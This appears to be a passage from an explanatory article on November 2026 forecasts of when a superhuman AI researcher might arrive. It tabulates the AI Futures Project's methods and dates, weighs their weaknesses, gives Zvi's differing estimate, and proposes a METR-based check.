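OpenAI may have passed a threshold of its own. The Random Archivist reports in the personal blog *2027* that in November the company classified its Astra 6.2 model as having "High" capability for AI self-improvement.

### The forecasts of November 2026

The Anthropic study changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts more than any benchmark result had. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. The term means, roughly, that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human team without AI. On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues forecast that such a researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance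 that AI would be able to do all white-collar work by the end of 2027.

They used several methods:

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent progress in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
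| Keep only the model's simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The strongest argument for these forecasts is that they now use employees' reports, records of automated work and an estimate of the speed of progress, instead of starting from a single benchmark. All of them give dates within about 18 months of each other. Most of the methods leave out further acceleration from AI, so the true dates could be earlier.

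The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because several of the methods use data from Anthropic and assume its recent pace will continue. If Anthropic's acceleration was partly due to catching up, several of the dates would be too early for the same reason. The February date also depends on a small and unusual part of the model, since fewer than 4% of Kokotajlo's earlier simulations had reached a speedup of 1.7 by November. The date moved later when the simulations also had to match a speedup of 1.2 in May.

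The authors published quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and they warned that the modelling might contain errors. They had not yet worked out why their earlier model had been so wrong, so it is hard to tell whether the same model, restricted to the simulations that fit, is now reliable.

Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that the predicted dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at slightly below 50%. Assuming no deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised, but not shocked, if none had appeared by the end of 2028. He also thinks many people are reacting so strongly to METR's report because they had ignored what the companies were saying about their own progress.

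Forecasters can check part of this disagreement before 2028. A superhuman AI researcher would have to be able to design experiments and evaluations that experts want to use. If METR repeats its test in late 2027 and its staff still find none of the models' evaluations useful, the AI Futures Project's forecast will almost certainly be wrong, even if the models score high on checkable tasks.
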